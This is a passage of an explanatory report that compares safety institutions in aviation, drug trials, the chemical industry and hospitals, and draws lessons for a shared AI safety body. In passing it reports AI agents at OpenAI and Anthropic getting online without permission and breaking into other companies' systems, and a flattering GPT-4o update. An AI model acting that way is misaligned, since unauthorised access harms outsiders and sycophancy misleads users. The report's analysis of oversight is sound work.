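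In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to follow the new instructions while Boeing rewrote the software.

On 10 March 2019 the same software pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew switched off the motor, as the bulletin advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. Someone then restored the power, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. Their American and French counterparts accepted that it played a central part, but objected that the final report included too little about the crew's handling of the aircraft, including its speed.

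The airline already had the alert before the second crash, so a faster one would not have prevented it. The airline needed the test results Boeing had kept to itself, or a regulator willing to ground the aircraft in November. IOSA examines how airlines operate, not how manufacturers design software, so it could not have helped much either. WANO's reviews had a similar gap before Fukushima.

OpenAI made a comparable decision on a smaller scale in July 2026, when it resumed testing without knowing why its agents were getting online. When a shared AI body issues an alert, it should therefore state what the developer has not yet explained and recommend whether others should stop similar work until the developer has explained it. An aviation regulator can turn such a recommendation into an order, but a voluntary AI body would have to rely on its members to follow it.

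### Which of aviation's advantages AI has

Airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, so a fault that one airline finds in a 737 matters to every other airline that flies 737s. AI developers each build their own models, and a fault in one may not exist in another. But several developers use the same contractors, software packages and testing methods, and they can apply a warning about any of these as easily as airlines can apply one about a shared engine part. A single developer's customers are also like airlines that fly the same type of aircraft, since they all run the same model.

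An aircraft type stays in service for decades, long enough for a fix to repay its cost, but AI models last for months. Lessons about monitoring and test environments are likely to stay useful longer than lessons about a particular model's behaviour.

Anyone can also calculate aviation's accident rate, because accidents are defined and flights are counted. IATA counts an event as an accident if it involves a death, the loss of the aircraft, or major structural damage costing more than $1 million, and airlines flew 38.7 million flights in 2025. But IATA has not adjusted the damage threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder accidents now count. AI has no agreed definition of a mishap and no published total of agent runs. Developers could agree on definitions of narrow events, such as unauthorised network connections, and publish their run totals, which would allow rates per 100,000 runs.

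AI developers can store every command an agent gave and much of its written reasoning, which is a fuller record than the measurements and cockpit sound that a flight recorder stores. Anthropic relied on such records to find its agents' break-ins. However, developers decide what to keep and who may read it. In aviation, international rules require governments to investigate accidents and publish the results, although IATA reports that investigators completed only 63% of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as those rules require.

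As with nuclear power, the largest difference from AI is the regulator. The FAA licenses pilots, airlines and aircraft designs, and can withdraw permission to fly. That power makes immunity valuable to ASRS reporters, and it allowed the FAA to ground the 737 MAX, though too late. Amodei has proposed an AI regulator modelled on aviation's, but the United States does not have one. Until it does, an American system of protected reporting for AI would have less to offer, because few developers or engineers face a penalty that the government could promise to waive.

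## Medicines: monitoring committees and pooled safety reports

Drug companies, like aircraft makers, need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new product. But drug companies also expose people to the product in stages, which makes medicine the closest precedent for the staged release of AI models.

After laboratory and animal studies, a company gives a new drug to a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose (phase 1). It then tries the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients (phase 2), and compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more (phase 3). A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. Safety monitoring continues once the drug is on sale, because some harms are too rare or too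 slow to appear in trials. According to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, about 4% of new drugs leave the market because of serious harms that the trials missed.

### How a monitoring committee works

In most large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. This blinding stops people's hopes from biasing the results, but it also stops the doctors from noticing that more patients are dying in one group. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee. *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), by the American law firm Hall Render, describes it as a team of experts who regularly review the data and advise the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) to continue, modify or stop the trial.

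The committee can discuss matters such as recruitment with the sponsor in an open session. It then reviews the results for each group in a closed session, and the sponsor does not see them. It keeps separate minutes of the two sessions, and the FDA can ask for both sets once the trial is over, according to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*. The steering committee that runs the trial should stay blinded and meet the monitoring committee only in open sessions (Clinical Leader, 2024). A sponsor that knew its drug was doing slightly better might be tempted to change the trial partway through.

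The law firm King & Spalding notes that the FDA also wants the committee to see how well the drug is working. Five extra deaths from side effects would be a reason to stop a trial of a headache pill, but perhaps not a trial of a cancer drug that had prevented fifty deaths.

Before the trial starts, the committee usually agrees on a stopping rule. A simple one compares the death rates in the two groups:

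*z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the death rates in groups of *n₁* and *n₂* patients, and *p* is the rate in both groups combined. The bottom of the fraction measures how far apart the two rates would typically be by chance. In a single analysis, researchers usually take a *z* above about 2 as evidence of a real difference. A committee that used that threshold at each of five looks would have about a 14% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% for one look. Under the Haybittle–Peto rule, a committee therefore recommends stopping early only if *z* exceeds 3. Many committees accept weaker evidence when the drug seems harmful.

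The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US government's heart institute ran in the late 1980s, shows why this matters. Doctors were widely prescribing drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, assuming this would prevent sudden death. By the spring of 1989, 56 of the 730 patients taking two of these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, a difference of about 3.9 standard errors. On the committee's advice, the investigators took the patients off both drugs. Patients had been in the trial for ten months on average, so another ten months at the same rates would have meant about 34 more deaths in the treated group than in the placebo group.

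The committee protected the patients in its own trial, but an earlier warning could have protected many others. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes a small early trial of a drug of this class in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. The trial was not published, so other doctors could not learn from it. The article, which argues for open data, attributes about 50,000 American deaths a year in the 1980s to these drugs.

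The case for monitoring committees rests mostly on trials like this one, not on comparisons of outcomes with and without a committee. A simple comparison would be misleading, because sponsors are more likely to appoint committees for large trials of dangerous treatments. The FDA Law Blog points out that a committee may also allow a sponsor to continue a trial it would otherwise have had to end, because the committee can see whether the benefits justify the risks.

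A monitoring committee can only advise the sponsor, who normally chooses and pays its members. American rules require a committee only for a narrow class of research, mainly emergency studies of patients who cannot give consent. But a sponsor cannot easily ignore a written warning that patients are dying, because the regulator can later read the committee's minutes and refuse to approve the drug.

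### The TGN1412 trial

Monitoring cannot protect the people in a trial if they all take the drug before any of them has had time to react to it. On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave infusions to eight healthy men, ten minutes apart. Two received a placebo. The other six were the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had designed to stimulate T cells, which are part of the immune system.

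All six volunteers fell ill within about 90 minutes, with severe headaches, back pain and nausea, as their doctors recount in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006). They were having a cytokine storm, in which the immune system floods the body with signaling chemicals. Their lungs and kidneys began to fail. All survived, though one spent 21 days in intensive care.

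The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so the first man could not have reported one before 8.50, when staff were already giving the fifth dose. If they had waited two hours after the first dose, they would almost certainly have harmed one man instead of six. Staff could not have got a warning from blood tests in time either, because the trial's plan was to send samples to an outside laboratory, which analysed them eight hours after the infusions.

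The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) uses an invented example to explain why the interval matters. Suppose a researcher is 99% sure that a drug harms one person in 1,000, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it harms 80% of people. The chance that the first volunteer has a bad reaction is then only about 0.9%. If he does have one, the drug probably harms 80% of people, and the chance that the second volunteer will react rises to about 71%. The researcher can use this information to protect the second volunteer only by waiting for the first result before giving the next dose.

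The starting dose was also too high. Although it was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, later calculations suggested that it was enough to occupy about 90% of the drug's targets in the human body. Companies testing drugs that might overstimulate an important system commonly aim for no more than 10%.

### Why two reviews did not stop it

TeGenero's own documents had raised the possibility of a cytokine storm, because an older antibody against a related target had caused one. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, could have refused permission for the trial. But according to the Royal Statistical Society, the MHRA's medical assessor did not question the use of healthy volunteers, the short intervals between dosing one volunteer and the next, or the plans for dealing with a cytokine storm.

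A local ethics committee reviewed the trial separately and asked for a clinical immunologist's opinion. It received three responses. Only one, on TeGenero's notepaper, dealt directly with the trial's design, and it described the risk of a cytokine storm as low. The committee approved the trial without questioning a plan to dose eight men within two hours.

The regulator had the power to refuse but did not get independent advice on the immunology. The ethics committee asked for expert advice, but the most relevant reply came from the company that wanted to run the trial. An AI safety panel would have the same weakness if it relied on a developer's own staff to explain the risks of a new model.

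### What the Duff group recommended

The government asked an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, a senior medical adviser, to investigate. It concluded that the animal studies had met the rules of the time but had not predicted a safe dose. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) summarises its main recommendations for drugs that might carry a high risk:

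- Researchers should think carefully about whether to use healthy volunteers at all.
- They should base the starting dose on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in people, not on the largest amount that seemed harmless in animals.
- They should dose one volunteer at a time and observe each for long enough before continuing.
- Regulators should take outside expert advice before they approve a first trial.

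The new method of choosing a dose came from a joint task force of two British trade associations, so competing companies helped write a safer common standard. A government laboratory also reproduced the reaction in human cells, according to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*, so regulators could require other companies to run a similar test.

From 1 May 2006, before Duff's group had reported, the MHRA stopped approving first trials of antibodies and similar drugs without an opinion from a national panel of experts, the Commission on Human Medicines. Sponsors of six such trials that had not yet started agreed to suspend them until the panel had reviewed them. The new rule combined the panel's advice with the regulator's power, so their effects are hard to separate, but the history suggests that both were needed. The MHRA already had its power when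 it approved TGN1412 in January 2006, and a panel without that power could only have asked TeGenero to reconsider.

According to *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review of antibody design, the Duff recommendations have considerably affected how companies run first trials. It is much harder to estimate how many volunteers they have saved, because disasters on this scale were already rare before 2006.

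### Sharing the results of failed trials

Duff's group also examined whether companies could have learned from one another's failures. In its interim report, the group found that there was no access to information about past trials stopped for safety reasons (Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*). A sponsor could not check whether a similar antibody had harmed someone in a trial that another company had quietly abandoned. In its final report, the group proposed a database, confidential at first, through which regulators in different countries could exchange warnings from unpublished animal studies. It suggested something similar for phase 1 trials, including those that went badly.

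The industry had once pooled some of this information. From the late 1980s, a European trade association of phase 1 research units inspected each member every two years and collected confidential reports of serious adverse events every year. According to the Royal Statistical Society, members recorded 128 such events between 1991 and 1998, while volunteers entered trials 65,205 times, a rate of about one event per 500 entries. The association closed in 2003 because membership had fallen, and the organisation that took over its work did not continue the sharing.

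Even if the association had survived, its average could have been falsely reassuring. In the days after the TGN1412 trial, people cited the good safety record of first trials to reassure the public, but that record came mostly from conventional chemical drugs. The MHRA found that it had approved protocols for only 40 first trials of antibodies since May 2004. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they used years of safe chatbot conversations to estimate the risk of a new kind of agent.

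### Finding a signal in pooled reports

Pooled reporting of harm from medicines already on sale goes back to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Doctors in different countries each saw a few cases, which made the pattern hard to recognise. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) started a programme to combine national reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation, runs it for more than 180 countries and regions. Its database held over 40 million reports by the end of 2024 (*VigiBase*).

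Analysts look for a harm that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. This invented example shows the idea:

| | Reports of liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| All other drugs | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

Liver failure is five times as common in reports about the new drug as in reports about the others. This is a signal that specialists should investigate. They read the 25 reports to see whether the patients were already ill or taking something else, and whether they recovered after stopping the drug. The ratio alone cannot prove that the drug caused the liver failure, because a frightening news story, for example, can prompt doctors to report one side effect far more often than others.

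Analysts can use this method without knowing how many people take each drug. It can also work when most harm goes unreported. Doctors and patients are thought to report fewer than 10% of serious reactions, but if they missed the same proportion for every drug and every harm, the ratio would stay the same.

The method works badly when a drug's side effect is a common illness. A doctor may suspect a new drug when a patient develops a rare kind of liver failure, but if a 65-year-old patient has a heart attack, the doctor will probably blame age, smoking or bad luck and not report it.

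### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused this kind of common illness. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

The first strong warning came in 2000 from a Merck trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with arthritis. Vioxx caused about half as many serious stomach problems (*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*). But 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen (*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*). If the groups were equal in size, about 20 patients on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen had heart attacks, a difference with a *z*-score of about 3.3.

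VIGOR had a monitoring board, which let the trial run to its end. The difference in heart attacks between the Vioxx and naproxen groups was large enough to notice, but people disagreed about its cause. The trial had no placebo group, so the VIGOR paper could suggest that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx had done no harm.

Merck had other evidence that could have helped settle the question. In April 2001, its internal analysis of two combined trials in people with Alzheimer's disease found significantly more deaths among those taking Vioxx. *Reporting bias in medical research* records that Merck neither disclosed this analysis to the FDA nor published it promptly. A monitoring committee usually sees only its own trial, so someone else needed to compare all the Vioxx trials, and only Merck had the data to do so.

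The FDA had the power to do more with what it knew. Scientists urged it to ask for further safety trials, but it asked only for changes to the drug's label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Warnings about heart attacks and strokes appeared on the label in April 2002, almost two years after the FDA received the VIGOR results.

A monitoring board eventually helped end sales of Vioxx. It was overseeing APPROVe, a trial of whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, which this time compared Vioxx with a placebo. Patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment, with about 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients. The board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide the same month.

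Estimates of the harm vary widely. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events* multiplies the 16 extra cases per 1,000 by 80 million users to get a potential 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes worldwide. That is probably too high, because many people took the drug for much less time than the patients in the trial. *Why we need easy access to all data* gives an estimate of about 10,000 deaths in the United States, and *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* gives one of 40,000 to 60,000.

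Merck's control of the research made independent judgement harder. The published report of another Vioxx trial, ADVANTAGE, omitted some participants' deaths. Its first author, an academic, later said that "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and wrote the first draft. He had relied on the heart data Merck gave him.

Merck's competitors might also have had useful evidence. According to *Why we need easy access to all data*, Pfizer denied at an FDA hearing in 2005 that its related drug, celecoxib, caused heart attacks, although the company had unpublished evidence that it did. A body that held every company's trials could have investigated much earlier whether the danger was limited to Vioxx or shared by the whole class of drugs.

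### What staged AI releases could borrow

The most useful lesson for AI developers is to wait at each stage of a release for as long as the harm takes to appear. If OpenAI had given its flattering GPT-4o update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users and waited a week, long enough for the flattery to show, about five million people would have received it. A developer could run agents in small batches and read the records of each batch before starting the next. Waiting without reading the records would not have exposed the break-ins by Anthropic's agents, which went unnoticed for weeks.

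A monitoring committee could also help during a staged release. Its members would compare conversations with the old and new versions of a model, and recommend a rollback if, say, the new one encouraged harmful plans twice as often. The company's managers would not see user engagement figures until the committee had finished, so those figures could not outweigh the testers' doubts as they did at OpenAI.

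Comparing versions would miss some harms. In a drug trial, the committee counts what happens to the patients, who are the people at risk. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was not a user of either version. To catch such harms, the committee would also have to read records of what agents did to outsiders. A developer may also change a model's instructions every few days, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial, so the developer would have to tell the committee about each change.

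The method for finding signals is easier to transfer because it does not need the total number of agent runs, which is missing. If unauthorised network connections made up 4% of the reports about one model and 1% of the reports about all others, investigators would have a reason to look at that model first. However, the method can only show that one model is unusual, so it might miss a problem like sycophancy, which is common across the industry.

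If no regulator backs the committee, developers could put some pressure on themselves by promising that if they reject a recommendation to stop, they will publish it and explain why.

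## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers could not compare members with non-members. Most American chemical firms stayed outside their industry's shared programme, Responsible Care, but plants above a certain size had to report their pollution and serious accidents to the government whether or not their firm had joined. Economists could therefore test whether members did better than similar non-members.

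### A response to Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company later had another leak at a plant in West Virginia. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except near the plants, people did not distinguish between companies, so a careful firm could do little to repair its reputation on its own.

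The American chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. In the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, and each had to adopt the programme to remain a member. According to *Voluntary Codes*, trade associations in many other countries did not make adoption a condition of membership.

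The programme's six codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the safe use of products. Together they listed more than 100 management practices, but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

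Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. No outsider had to check it. The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a firm for breaking the codes. Instead, it relied on meetings where leading firms could embarrass the laggards, an approach that one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, sent its own inspectors and had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

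Expulsion would have been a weak threat anyway. Jennifer Nash, who has compared trade associations' environmental codes, notes that a firm can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without being a member.

### Whether members cut pollution faster

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the plants. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factories' emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by their danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its size and type:

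*relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and branch of industry*

A firm improved on this measure if it cleaned up faster than its peers. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.07. The difference is small compared with the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, which was about 0.4 points.

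King and Lenox also compared absolute emissions before and after the programme's launch. From 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members cut theirs less than 2 points a year faster. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the study period.

These comparisons adjusted for firms' size, fame and earlier pollution, but members might have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, so King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. Firms still appeared to improve more slowly while they were members, but the 95% interval ran from 0.15 points slower to 0.01 points faster. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had probably not helped, but were more cautious about saying it had done harm.

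In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise that test because few firms joined or left. They also distrust the production figures King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

The study uses instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the outcome. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. The pressure does not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so the study can estimate the programme's effect there from the variation in membership that such pressures explain. The method fails if Dow copies its cleaner process from one plant to the other.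 Statistical checks found no such problem but could not rule it out.

In an early version of the study, with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership had no significant effect on toxic air pollution per employee. The 95% interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The version that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms over the same years. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The estimated effect evidently depends on the sample and method, but neither version suggests that the programme reduced pollution.

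Their study was not designed to explain why membership might increase pollution. They suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that firms may have joined instead of cleaning up. They also acknowledge that non-members may have cut pollution in response to the programme, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

### Whether members had fewer accidents

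The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, but may have been more dangerous to begin with. To allow for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules required plants to control these pollutants whether or not they joined the programme, so a firm with a high share had less extra work to do under the pollution code. The equipment used to control these pollutants should not affect the risk of accidents such as tank explosions.

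The table gives annual accidents per 100 plants. "Related accidents" are those that involved leaks, high pressure, fires or explosions, or in which inspectors found a breach of a safety rule related to the codes.

| | All accidents | Related accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Members, as modelled with the programme | 1.32 | 0.95 |
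| Members, as modelled without it | 4.31 | 6.70 |

The model implies that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69% reduction, but this result is significant only at the 10% level. The estimated average effect across all plants in the industry, including non-members, is 1.8 fewer accidents per 100 plants, with a 95% interval from about 4 fewer to 0.4 more. The effect on fatal accidents is not significant.

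The last row of the table also cannot be right. The count of all accidents includes every related accident, so members could not have had 6.70 related accidents and only 4.31 in total. The estimate for all accidents also depends on the claim that, without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members.

In the published study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with non-members' plants that were similar in the available records. This gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Matching cannot adjust for unrecorded dangers, so it may understate the effect if members' plants had more of them. The programme may well have prevented some accidents, but the 69% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

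### Why accidents could fall while emissions did not

If both findings are right, the most likely explanation is that firms had more to gain from preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use a figure of $26 million for the property damage from a typical accident, and a safer firm can also save on insurance and legal claims. Managers can often reduce accidents by paying more attention to safety and correcting mistakes, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Responsible Care encouraged such attention by making chief executives sign a safety report and answer to their peers at regional meetings.

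Cutting emissions often means redesigning a process or buying new equipment. Many of the chemicals in the register were not regulated, so a firm that spent millions reducing them might get nothing back.

Accidents are also more visible than emissions. An explosion can make the news that day, and the plant's owner is easy to identify. The public could look up emissions in the register, but any illness the emissions caused might appear years later and be impossible to trace to one factory. Managers may also have put accidents first because Bhopal was an accident. King and Lenox add that the programme's founders wanted to protect the industry's reputation, which a trade association can do by improving public perceptions without solving the underlying problem.

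An AI agent breaking into another company's systems is more like a chemical explosion, while sycophancy is more like pollution. A break-in has an identifiable victim, and stricter monitoring can help prevent it. Sycophancy does a little harm to many people, some of whom enjoy it, and a developer that reduces it may lose users. A voluntary body could probably get its members to act on break-ins more easily than on sycophancy, even though outsiders bear much of the damage from break-ins.

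### The move to outside auditors

The association introduced a voluntary peer review in 1996. In an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that reviewers checked whether a firm had suitable management systems, but did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions.

By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so members no longer had to do much more than the law required. That year the association announced a new management system with compulsory certification by independent auditors. The Duke Chronicle reported Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and Yosie, the programme's vice president, replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes.

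Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. Auditors visit the headquarters and some plants, and firms must renew the certificate every three years. A firm must show that it has a system for setting and pursuing goals and that it is making progress, but the standard does not cap emissions.

To test whether the auditors made a difference, two studies compared the change in members' performance after 2005 with the change among non-members. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), the published version of the emissions study, examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

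Certification may still have helped despite these results. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit. Members also knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and any improvements they made early would count in the "before" period. If the original programme had already prevented many accidents, there would have been fewer left for certification to prevent.

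The later work also raises a doubt about the earlier accident study. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that firms with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join, and their argument depends on this. Li and colleagues (2017) report in an appendix that such firms were less likely to join, a relationship about equally strong, using a model with different controls. The relationship may have changed over time, but the conflicting results make it harder to trust the explanation behind the 69% estimate.

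Outside audits have a better record elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues consider two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, to be the most systematic. Both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care based its certification on that standard, so it is unclear why certification had no visible effect on its members.

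### Who joins a voluntary body

King and Lenox found that in 1990, firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the least desirable participants. Free riding is a separate problem, in which a firm benefits from others' efforts without doing its share, either as a non-member or as a nominal member. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats both as obstacles to self-regulation, along with moral hazard, which here means that members may reduce their efforts once the body's reputation protects them. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

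These invented figures show how adverse selection can arise. Membership is worth $5 million a year to a dirty firm, because it calms neighbours and helps in court, but only $1 million to a clean firm that people already trust. The paperwork costs $100,000, while following the codes properly would cost the dirty firm $8 million. If nobody checks, the dirty firm joins and changes nothing. Outsiders gradually learn that membership means little, and the clean firm may not join. If auditors can expel firms that do not comply, the dirty firm stays out and membership is again a sign that a firm follows the codes. If proper compliance cost only $4 million, the dirty firm would join and clean up to avoid being expelled.

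The evidence supports only part of this explanation. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving the programme or that dirty ones were rushing to join after 1990. Large and well-known firms were more likely to belong, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

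Attracting poor performers is not necessarily a failure, since those firms have the most to learn from others and some may join for that reason. A shared AI safety body that admitted only the most careful developers would miss the ones most likely to cause a mishap. Because membership of AI bodies is voluntary, it would need to attract careless developers and then make them change.

Some scholars believe that embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good practice can improve the conduct of a programme's members without formal penalties. Responsible Care had all three, but its members did not cut pollution faster than non-members. King and Lenox proposed that "informed outsiders", such as regulators or independent certifiers, should judge members and impose penalties. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective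 programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, often combined with outside checks. The weak results of certification suggest that auditors need to examine a firm's effects on the outside world as well as its management system.

King and Lenox could compare chemical firms because American law made plants publish their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no equivalent public register, so the public could not tell a careful member of a safety body from one that had joined to deflect criticism.

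## Hospitals: trials and comparisons of shared review

Hospitals allow stronger tests of shared review than chemical plants, reactors or airlines. The United States alone has more than 4,000 hospitals, many do the same operations, and they record every death, so researchers can compare hospitals that take part in a review programme with similar hospitals that do not. In Britain, doctors have even assigned peer review at random.

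Researchers cannot use raw death rates, because a hospital that accepts sicker patients will lose more of them however good its surgeons are. Instead, they estimate each patient's risk *r* from details such as age and other illnesses, then add up the risks:

*expected deaths = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ*

If 1,000 patients have an average 4% risk of death, about 40 would be expected to die. A hospital where only 30 die has had 25% fewer deaths than expected. Adjusting for risk this way depends on complete records, since it cannot account for an illness that nobody wrote down.

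### Heart surgery in northern New England

In 1987 heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont formed a study group in response to federal figures on deaths at individual hospitals. They began collecting their own data on every coronary bypass, an operation that routes blood around a blocked heart artery.

The group then tried to save lives by giving surgeons their results, training them in methods for improving care, and arranging for them to visit one another's hospitals. *A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality associated with coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (O'Connor, Plume and colleagues, 1996) covers more than 15,000 patients who had the operation between 1987 and 1993. After the programme, 74 fewer patients died than the researchers had expected, a reduction of 24%.

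The study had no concurrent control group. The researchers based the expected number of deaths on the same hospitals' earlier results, but bypass surgery was becoming safer elsewhere too. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali and colleagues, 1997) reported that in Massachusetts, which had no statewide system for reporting surgeons' results, the risk-adjusted death rate was 35% lower in 1992 than in 1990, and 42% lower in 1994. These falls were comparable to those in northern New England and in New York, which had a statewide programme. Death rates among patients in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, followed similar trends across the country.

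Massachusetts surgeons may have learned from their neighbours' published work, in which case the comparison understates the visits' effect. But most of the 24% fall could have happened without the visits. The participating surgeons evidently found the programme worthwhile, since Managed Care's *Cardiologists Call Collaboration Heart of Effort To Improve Care* reports that after 16 years the group had made dozens of visits and included nine hospitals.

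Newer research has the same design weakness. *Data-driven coaching to improve statewide outcomes in CABG*, a Brazilian study from 2024, reports that deaths after bypass surgery fell by 61.7% once hospital teams received training. The study compared patients before and after the training, but not with patients at untrained hospitals over the same period, and the fall was only just statistically significant.

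### Comparative results without visits

Many American hospitals belong to the American College of Surgeons' National Surgical Quality Improvement Program. The program collects data on operations and shows each hospital how its results compare with others'. In February 2015, the medical journal *JAMA* published two studies that used comparison groups to test whether this feedback made surgery safer.

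Osborne and colleagues studied about 1.2 million Medicare patients who had surgery between 2003 and 2012. They matched 263 hospitals that joined the programme with 526 similar hospitals that did not, to see whether the members improved more. The table shows members' adjusted results, from Newswise's *Study examines link between surgical quality improvement program and outcomes, costs* (2015).

| Outcome | Before joining | Three years after joining |
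|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Serious complications | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Repeat operations | 0.45% | 0.49% |
| Readmission to hospital | 12.8% | 13.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Medicare's payments to the hospitals did not fall either.

Etzioni and colleagues examined nearly 350,000 hospital stays at 113 academic hospitals from 2009 to 2013, about half of them at hospitals in the programme. According to ECRI (2015), an organisation that studies patient safety, they found no difference in complications or deaths. In Mayo Clinic's *Surgical metrics do not provide a clear path to improvement*, Etzioni explains that his team wanted to know whether members improved differently over time, not whether they had better outcomes. Comparing change over time avoids the problem with the airline audits, where the safest airlines may simply have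 been the most likely to pass.

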